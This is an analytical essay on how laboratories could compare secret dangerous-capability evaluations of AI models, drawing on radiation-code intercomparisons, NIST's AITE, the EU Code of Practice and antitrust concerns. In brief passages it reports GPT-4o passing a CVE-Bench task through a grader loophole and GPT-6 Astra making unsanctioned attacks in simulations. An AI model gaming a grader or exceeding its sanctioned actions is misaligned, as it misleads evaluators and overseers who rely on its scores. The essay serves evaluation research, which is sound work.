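Laboratories could avoid separate sets by giving their items to a body they all trust, which would then run every model. NIST began a programme of this kind in July 2026 and describes it in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the models on the sealed data with common metrics and publishes a leaderboard with the uncertainty of each score.

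NIST's AITE programme does not yet test dangerous capabilities. Its public page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, lists the first three subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in video. At launch, NIST had results from one model. It plans to add a few tests and models at first and eventually run hundreds of tasks. NIST also warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

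NIST protects the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for material that is sensitive but not classified. That protection may be enough for many cyber tasks, but test items that contain details of weapons could require a host that can handle classified material.

A programme like AITE solves the contamination problem as long as the test items stay secret, and its scores for different models are directly comparable. But it does not compare evaluators. One organisation chooses the prompts, tools and grader, so any fault in them affects every score, and no other organisation has produced scores to check them against.

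The custodian could fix this by accepting procedures as well as models. Each laboratory would submit its harness, prompts and grader as software, and the custodian would run all of them on the same sealed items and the same model. The laboratories would get the narrow margin that shared items allow, without seeing the items. But they could not read the records of failed runs, which is how evaluators find most faults. The custodian's staff would have to read the records for them and describe each fault without revealing the item.

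This reading matters because a secret item can still be flawed. CAISI uses a partly private version of CVE-Bench, a test in which the model has to exploit a known software flaw. One task required sending a specially formed request to put a server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success. NIST found several such loopholes by searching the run records. The benchmark's developers have since closed loopholes in the public version, where any user can find and report one, but far fewer people are looking for faults in a secret set.

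Test items are hard to keep secret if the model runs on its developer's servers, because every item then passes through them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing needs privacy for both the company's model and the evaluator's items, and that current methods protect the evaluator poorly. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission. An evaluator would usually have to take the company's word that it had complied.

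One technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even its operator cannot read. The company would load its model, the evaluator would load the test items, and only the score would come out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) judge in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

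### Vetted evaluators exchange sealed items

Two evaluators could also exchange test items directly and agree not to publish them or pass them to a developer. Each would run both sets with its own procedure. This is close to a proficiency test under ISO 13528, and it would expose execution faults that a single custodian would miss.

An exchange also shows whether evaluators have fitted their procedures to their own items. Suppose that on A's items, laboratory A measures 60% and laboratory B measures 45%, while on B's items A measures 50% and B measures 55%. A leads by 15 points on its own items and trails by 5 on B's. Averaged over both sets, A's procedure is 5 points better, and each laboratory has an advantage of about 10 points on its own items. Neither laboratory could have discovered this alone. Differences in difficulty between the two sets don't affect the conclusion, because both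 laboratories ran both sets.

Each lab could publish a cryptographic hash of its test items, code and run records before the two compare scores, to prove that it has not changed its first results. A hash is a short string that reveals nothing useful about these files but changes if anyone alters them.

The weakness of an exchange is that more people see the items. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards that other industries use when outsiders handle confidential material, including non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. They propose these mainly to protect AI companies from evaluators, but the same measures would protect one evaluator's items from another's staff. These safeguards can't make people forget what they have seen, and Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works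 for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to the next.

Vetting also takes time, and evaluators have little of it. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Two evaluators would therefore do better to arrange an exchange when no launch is under way, using a model that is already public.

When AI companies exchange test items, contamination is a harder problem than misuse, because the companies already handle dangerous material but the recipient also trains models. The recipient could restrict the items to a team that has no part in training, but the sender would find this difficult to check. Exchanges between government institutes or between independent evaluators avoid this conflict. Companies that do exchange items should probably choose a small number that they are willing to retire afterwards. Twenty items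 would give a margin of about 7 points.

### Everyone tests one reference model

Labs that won't share any test items can each run their own items on a common reference model. A model with public weights suits this purpose because every lab can keep an identical copy indefinitely and test it in-house.

Suppose that the reference model scores 40% and a new model scores 60% on laboratory A's items, and that they score 20% and 40% respectively on laboratory B's. The laboratories' scores for the new model differ by 20 points, but both laboratories find that it scores 20 points higher than the reference model, which the new model's scores alone would not show.

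They still can't tell why B's scores are lower. B may have harder items or weaker elicitation, and either could lower both models' scores by the same amount. Subtracting the reference model's score removes the effect of item difficulty, but it also hides any fault in the procedure that affects both models equally. A reference model is therefore much less useful for finding a bad parser than for checking claims about progress.

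The subtraction can also make the comparison less precise, because each laboratory now has two noisy scores instead of one. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two models' success rates across items. If the reference model has the same variances as the new one, the variance of the difference between the laboratories' estimates of improvement is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left[2\sigma_b^2(1-\rho) + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{K}\right]$$

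With the earlier numbers, the margin falls from 11.3 points to 6.8 if the correlation is 0.9, but rises to 11.8 if it is 0.5. The method reduces the margin only when the correlation is above 0.55, so the reference model needs to tend to fail the same items as the model under test. An old model that fails nearly everything would not help, because it would score close to zero on both sets however much they differed in difficulty. This is a real possibility for the hardest cyber tasks, where models with public weights have trailed the leading ones.

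### Public items stand in for secret ones

Each laboratory could also run a shared set of public items, chosen to resemble the secret ones, with the procedure it uses for its secret tests. In the 2024 pilot with Llama 3.1, school maths problems unrelated to weapons exposed a parser fault that could have lowered the score on any test that used that parser.

Public items work well for detecting this kind of execution error, but they predict a laboratory's score on dangerous material less well. A model may refuse a question about a real pathogen and answer a harmless one of the same form, so two laboratories that handle refusals differently could agree perfectly on the harmless items and disagree on the dangerous ones. The public items may also be in the model's training data. This is less of a problem for comparing laboratories than for measuring the model, because it raises both laboratories'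 scores. But if the model has memorised the answers, a weak procedure will score as well as a strong one, and the comparison will not show the difference.

Matching public questions to secret ones by difficulty is hard. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was for 22 language models. These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels. An expert who picks public questions that look as hard as the secret ones may therefore badly misjudge how hard they are for a model.

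Someone with access to both sets could instead match public questions to secret ones by how often several models answer them correctly. The match may not hold for later models. If the public questions mostly test recall of facts and the secret ones mostly test planning experiments, a model that improves only at recall will do better on the public questions but not on the secret ones.

### Publishing the procedure and the spread

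A laboratory can keep every test item secret and still publish how it ran the test and how much its results varied. The Canadian institute's post recommends transparency by default, including a description of the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. It makes exceptions for dangerous datasets, findings about how to defeat safeguards, and test sets at risk of contamination.

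They would also vary the detail by audience. The public would get enough to understand and judge the results. Governments and trusted evaluators could see sensitive material under controls, and a developer could see the specific weaknesses it has to fix. For a dangerous dataset, the institute suggests publishing how it was built and validated, along with descriptive data and perhaps some artificial examples.

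The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the material in a similar way for biology. It puts the research question, general method and main findings in the public tier, detailed methods in a tier for trusted networks, and private datasets in the most restricted tier. According to a footnote, evaluators might share proprietary datasets through trusted networks, which a sealed exchange would require.

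The Forum's members and advisers disagreed about elicitation. Many experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put this information in the trusted tier. This makes results harder to compare, because differences in elicitation are one of the main reasons two laboratories get different scores. The Forum does suggest publishing the number of hours spent on elicitation, which would at least show whether a low score followed an afternoon's work or a week's. Some experts also argued for more disclosure when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. This seems right, because weak elicitation could make that claim look true.

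To detect contamination, the Canadian institute proposes withholding part of a dataset as a control. If a model does much better on the published part than on the withheld part, it was probably trained on the published items. In its post, ISED does not say how much to withhold, but warns that a developer can use released items to generate similar ones for training, so only withholding a large proportion will reduce the risk substantially.

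This control also compares separate item sets. With 79 published and 79 sealed items from the same pool and ten attempts at each item, contamination could raise the published score by 10 points without exceeding the margin. An evaluator can improve the control by also running a model whose training ended before the published items came out. If that model scores equally well on both sets and the newer model scores higher on the published set, contamination is a much more likely explanation than a difference in difficulty.

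Laboratories should also state which kind of accuracy a published margin applies to. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of items, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider pool of similar items. In the example with 79 items, a laboratory could correctly report 60% with a margin of 2.4 points for benchmark accuracy or 8.0 points for generalised accuracy. If two laboratories with separate sets both published the narrower margin, readers could mistake a difference in items for a conflict between the results. Neither margin includes the effect of a different laboratory's procedure, which a laboratory cannot measure by rerunning its own test.

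Evaluators often fail to publish even the basic settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or token limit, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. That rate may not be typical of all benchmarks, because the few that several organisations choose to run are unusual. The results were public, so secrecy explains little of the missing information.

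### Biological evaluations across borders

A new working group is trying to improve the comparison of results without exchanging anything secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) plan *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, published in August 2026, describes a group of evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. NTI's biology programme and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, convene the group, and SecureBio gives technical advice.

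The group's first line of work is making results comparable. Its members will review published evaluations and decide which parts of the system and procedure evaluators must hold constant, and which may differ as long as reports say so. NTI gives the example that changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can alter the score, but reports don't always mention the setting. The group will also define what a report should contain so that others can reproduce or validate the result, and it plans to publish a common template.

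According to the plan, good reporting can show that two evaluators used different procedures or tested different systems, but not that their tests measure the same ability. One test might measure recall of facts about viruses and another the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Their scores would not be interchangeable even if both tests were fully documented. Where the published evidence doesn't support a comparison, the group intends to say so and describe the study that would settle the question.

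Members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and they may not share exact prompts, unpublished items or code. This rule probably makes it much easier for Chinese and American evaluators to attend the same meetings. It also rules out the most informative comparisons, because the group can't run a common set of sealed items or examine anyone's grader. The group would have missed a fault like the one in Singapore's parser unless the laboratory had published its code.

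One planned exercise does resemble an intercomparison. NTI wants participants to take the same published or hypothetical finding and say what they would decide about safeguards, deployment and release. The group will then work out whether any differences come from how they read the evidence, what threat they had in mind, or where they set their thresholds. This would measure how much participants disagree about how to turn a score into a decision, without requiring them to share test items.

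### Reproducibility in the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* promise that their evaluations of models with systemic risk will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and conditions.

In radiation-code terms, this is closer to repeating a result than to reproducing it with an independent method. An evaluation whose parser misread the same answers on every run would satisfy the definition. The internal validity requirement covers such faults. The Code suggests ways to demonstrate internal validity, such as varying the prompts and environment and inspecting the outputs in detail, but a company can do all of this itself.

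The Code gives examples of how a company can show that its results are reproducible. The company can point to a successful peer review or an independent reproduction. It can securely give the AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing such models, adequate amounts of its evaluation data, code and documentation, along with its elicitation techniques. It can also rely on publicly available interfaces, tools and technical standards. Because these are only examples, joined by "and/or", the Code doesn't oblige a company to have anyone else rerun a test. A separate provision does require outside evaluations, except for models similar to ones already judged safe and for companies that search in good time and find no qualified evaluator.

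According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show that they comply with the underlying law in ways other than following the Code, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Secure release to the AI Office is the Code's most promising provision for comparing secret tests. If several companies chose it, the Office would hold test items and code from all of them, and could in principle run one company's test on another's model. The Code does not require the Office to do this, and the companies would probably have to agree to it first.

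## Why research groups took part, and whether AI companies would

The EU's AI Office could compare several companies' secret tests, but probably only if the companies agreed. Any other comparison of evaluations also needs organisations that are willing to take part and let others see their unwelcome results. Dozens of radiative-transfer research groups did so voluntarily, although they had less at stake than AI companies do.

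### A comparison without a winner

According to *The intercomparison of radiation codes in climate models* (Ellingson and Fouquart, 1991), ICRCCM was initiated by the International Radiation Commission, an association of specialists in atmospheric radiation, and the Joint Scientific Committee of the World Climate Research Programme. Nearly all the participants worked for universities, weather services or public research institutes, so a bad result would not have lost them customers.

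Taking part could still harm a group's reputation somewhat, since other scientists might doubt the climate studies that had used a faulty code. The *Preface* to the project's papers acknowledges these professional risks and credits Fred Luther with persuading people to accept them. He argued that the comparison would show where the uncertainties were and help everyone write better codes. More than 60 scientists joined.

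Ellingson and colleagues write that the project aimed to find the range of differences between codes, not to name "The Best" one. They believed that participants shared their results because nobody was passing judgement. That is plausible, but no similar project had ranked codes from the start, so there is no comparison to test this explanation against.

Participants also got publications from the work. Fouquart and colleagues note that they spent a great deal of time on it without pay. In 1987 Stephen Fels of the Princeton laboratory proposed a special section of a journal, telling the editor that many participants wanted the results published in the refereed literature and that other scientists would cite the papers heavily. The section ended up with 15 papers. When it ran late, the authors could have published separately and sooner, but all declined.

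No more than 15 codes ran any of the cloudy longwave cases, apparently because several groups overestimated how hard these cases were.

### Revising and withdrawing results

ICRCCM's longwave participants had a year to revise their results and could also withdraw them. This made it safer to join, because a group could fix a bug before outsiders saw it. Shortwave participants also saw one another's results before publication, and four of the 30 sets of results dropped out.

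Revision removed real coding errors, but withdrawals make the remaining results agree better even if no code improves. Suppose the results follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and everyone more than $c$ standard deviations from the middle withdraws. The standard deviation of the remaining results is

$$\sigma_{\text{kept}} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\frac{2c\,\varphi(c)}{2\Phi(c)-1}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $c$ and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve below $c$. With $c = 1.5$, about 13% of the results disappear, the same share as four out of 30, and the standard deviation falls by 26%. The effect in ICRCCM was probably smaller, because participants withdrew results after finding specific errors, and not all of those results need have been outliers.

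Ellingson and colleagues partly dealt with this by plotting the 1984 results next to the 1988 results. Readers could see how the distribution had changed, although the later plot left out the withdrawn results.

### From shared results to named ones

The longwave participants later agreed to release their results to all scientists. Ellingson and colleagues expected that this would inevitably lead to rankings, so they published their own classification, with the investigators' names. It put a code in the best of four categories if its errors across the standard atmospheres stayed within 12 watts per square metre for the main fluxes and 0.6 for the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, and in the worst if they exceeded both limits. Ellingson's group called the limits arbitrary but very liberal, and cautioned that the categories did not show whether a code suited a particular purpose.

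The organisers put Ellingson's code in the best category, but they put one from Lawrence Livermore in the worst, even though Luther had worked there and one of the paper's three authors still did.

Scientists at the Princeton laboratory were even more open. When Fels and colleagues described the coding error that had weakened the laboratory's water-vapour continuum, they put an asterisk next to the publications that had used the faulty version, so readers could see which climate studies the error had affected. An AI company that finds a faulty grader could likewise list every model report whose scores came from it.

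### What CIRC offered

CIRC's organisers at first considered certifying radiation codes. After feedback from an international advisory panel, they changed the emphasis to "documenting" performance, according to IAMAS's *CIRC IRC report* (2021), a set of the organisers' slides from about 2008. They also let anyone download the reference results, dropping a plan to reserve them for registered participants.

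Registration still had advantages. On its page for the project, NASA promises registered participants news of corrections, a comparison of their results with other people's, and invitations to workshops and to co-author papers. The organisers kept the promise of co-authorship. In their first article, Oreopoulos and Mlawer thanked seven scientists for early submissions, and all seven were among the 15 people who wrote the main results paper.

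Even so, only 11 longwave codes took part, compared with 41 sets of results in ICRCCM. By then several centres shared the same code, which would have reduced the number. The public reference results may also have reduced it, because a group could download them, check its code in private and never mention a bad result. The codes in such a comparison may therefore be better than those whose groups didn't take part.

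One remedy is to make a group's credibility depend on reporting its results. IAMAS's *ICRCCM 1* (2021) describes a plan to put benchmark cases on a public website, so that anyone publishing a new code could include its results on cases the field recognised. Readers would notice if those results were missing. AI companies already publish a report with most major models, and customers or regulators could come to expect it to include results on a common set of test items.

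### What an AI company would risk

A radiation scientist who learns that a code is wrong can fix it and have a better code. But when outsiders get a higher score from an AI company's model than the company did, the company learns that its own elicitation was too weak. Correcting the mistake raises the model's dangerous-capability score, and the company may then have to add expensive safeguards, restrict who can use the model or delay its release. With a low score, the company avoids these measures and can tell customers that the model is safe.

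Competition makes it riskier for AI companies to be frank about their results. If one company publishes a high score and delays its model by two months, a rival that tested less thoroughly can take its customers during the delay, even if the rival's model is just as dangerous. Rivals can also use detailed results to learn what a model is good at and how to elicit those abilities. Someone who later sues the company can use a published disagreement as evidence.

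A company can avoid all this without lying. It can decline to take part, stop testing at a small token budget, or accept the comparison and then dismiss an awkward result on the grounds that the other laboratory used a different procedure. Outsiders would find that excuse hard to refute, because procedures often differ and do change scores.

Companies' current disclosures give some support to this pessimistic view. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tabulated what eight developers had disclosed about their tests of models from 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described tests in all four areas the table covered: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and scheming. Meta reported testing whether Llama 4 could help someone plan a biological or chemical attack, but did not explain how it ran the tests. The table has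 almost nothing from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Some of these gaps may exist because a company ran no test, rather than because it hid a bad result.

The incentives don't all favour low scores. A company can also use a high cyber score to advertise how capable its model is, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its "Critical" rating even though Irregular had failed to break into any fully hardened target with it. If OpenAI had wanted the lowest defensible rating, it could have emphasised Irregular's result much more. But a company can publish this kind of disagreement fairly comfortably, because its own testers found more than the outsiders did. Raising a rating because outsiders had found something the company's own staff had missed would be better evidence of frankness.

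### How far companies already cooperate

Rival AI companies share some safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a March 2025 agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and a February 2026 progress update on it. The agreement shows that competitors can set up a channel for sharing information and keep it going. It is weaker evidence that they would share disappointing test results, because a warning about an attacker helps every member and doesn't require anyone to admit to poor testing.

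Agreements with governments come closer to what an intercomparison needs. In August 2024 NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Joint American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within months. The developer doesn't write the evaluator's report, so it has less control over what the public hears. UK AISI has published findings that OpenAI would probably have preferred not to see published, including GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. But a company can usually refuse access the next time.

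OpenAI and Anthropic also published critical findings about each other's models in 2025, though mostly about behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities.

The newest public commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither Google nor Meta signed. A company could keep its promise without letting two evaluators test the same model or publishing what they found.

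This record suggests that companies would join a comparison if the result could not delay a product. A comparison of evaluators can meet this condition because it doesn't need a new model. If several laboratories tested a model that had been on sale for a year, a surprisingly high score would rarely force the developer to change its plans. The comparison would still show which laboratories had weak procedures, and a company whose tests had missed a third of the tasks the old model could do would have good reason to distrust its tests of the next one.

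Government institutes and independent evaluators could also take part before AI companies do. Like the radiation groups, they mainly risk their reputations, and they can run a model with public weights without its developer's permission.

### Agreeing on measurement and agreeing on conduct

Companies may also worry that cooperation is illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect formed an unlawful pact between competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said that safety work could go ahead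 without one.

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output most severely. They usually judge technical standards and exchanges of information by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

An intercomparison can stay on the safer side of this line if it covers only measurement. Two companies could agree to run the same 20 test items and publish their scores, and each would still decide alone what to do about the result. If they also agreed not to release any model that scores above 50%, they would be coordinating their conduct, and customers could argue that they had restricted supply.

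Some arrangements fall in between. Companies that promise to hold back their models until a comparison is finished have agreed on release timing, even if they meant only to agree on testing. A rival can learn from an unreleased model's scores what product is coming. A certificate like the one CIRC considered would also increase the risk if companies agreed to release only certified models. An organiser could reduce these risks by testing models that are already on sale, collecting the scores through an independent body and publishing them to everyone at once.

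The law remains uncertain, and the subscribers' suit may not settle whether rivals can share test items or unpublished scores, because it concerns slowing development. A company also has to consider the cost of defending even a case it would win. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance specifically on sharing items and scores would remove much of the doubt without allowing companies to agree on release dates.

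### Four ways to report the results

The organisers also have to decide who sees which results. The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule | Effect on participation | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Named results | Discourages organisations that expect to do badly | Who got each score, and with what procedure |
| Coded results | Reduces the risk, unless others can work out who is who | Every score, and how each unnamed participant did across the cases |
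| Spread only | Reduces the risk further | How much the scores differ, but little about why |
| Disclosure to a regulator only | Protects participants from rivals and the press, but not from the regulator | Almost nothing, unless the regulator publishes a summary |

Named results are the most useful to outsiders, who can match a score to a procedure and see whether the same organisation has trouble again. Oreopoulos and colleagues identified every code in CIRC and who submitted it. They also noted that their measure of overall error could be used to rank the codes. The prospect of being ranked might discourage a company from joining a similar exercise.

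Under the coding rule, the organisers replace participants' names with letters or numbers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency announced a comparison on these terms for codes that calculate doses of ionising radiation. Every participant would get a detailed report with all the results, and the organisers would keep participants anonymous even at the workshop.

Anonymous labels do little to hide identities in a small field. Fouquart and colleagues labelled their two line-by-line models LBL1 and LBL2, but their list of participants shows only two groups with such a model, so a reader had an even chance of guessing which was which. CIRC's first article left the codes in one figure unnamed, but noted that Model3 and Model4 could not change carbon dioxide in their sunlight calculations. The organisers' slides name two codes with the same limitation, probably the same two. AI evaluators would be at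 least as easy to recognise from their harnesses and token budgets, and in a comparison between two companies, each would know which score was the other's.

Publishing only the spread is the least informative of the three public rules, and it is a poor fit for capability tests. In the earlier example, where five teams measure 20% and a sixth measures 45%, readers would see only a mean of 24% and a standard deviation of 10 points. They would not know that one team had measured a much higher score than the rest. An organiser who uses this rule should at least publish the highest valid score too.

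Disclosure to a regulator allows the fullest exchange, since the regulator can see sealed items and run records that nobody could publish. It may not attract more companies, because a regulator, unlike a rival, can order changes or impose fines. Outside researchers would also be unable to catch a fault that the regulator missed.

A first exercise that includes companies should probably publish results under anonymous labels and add the names after a fixed period, such as six months. Participants could use that time to repair a parser or improve their elicitation, as the ICRCCM groups could repair their radiative-transfer codes. They should agree to this rule before anyone sees a score, because a company that already knows its result is embarrassing has a strong reason to refuse. The organiser should publish all first-round scores, including any that participants later withdraw. Government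 institutes could use their names from the start, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did when they tested Llama 3.1 in 2024.
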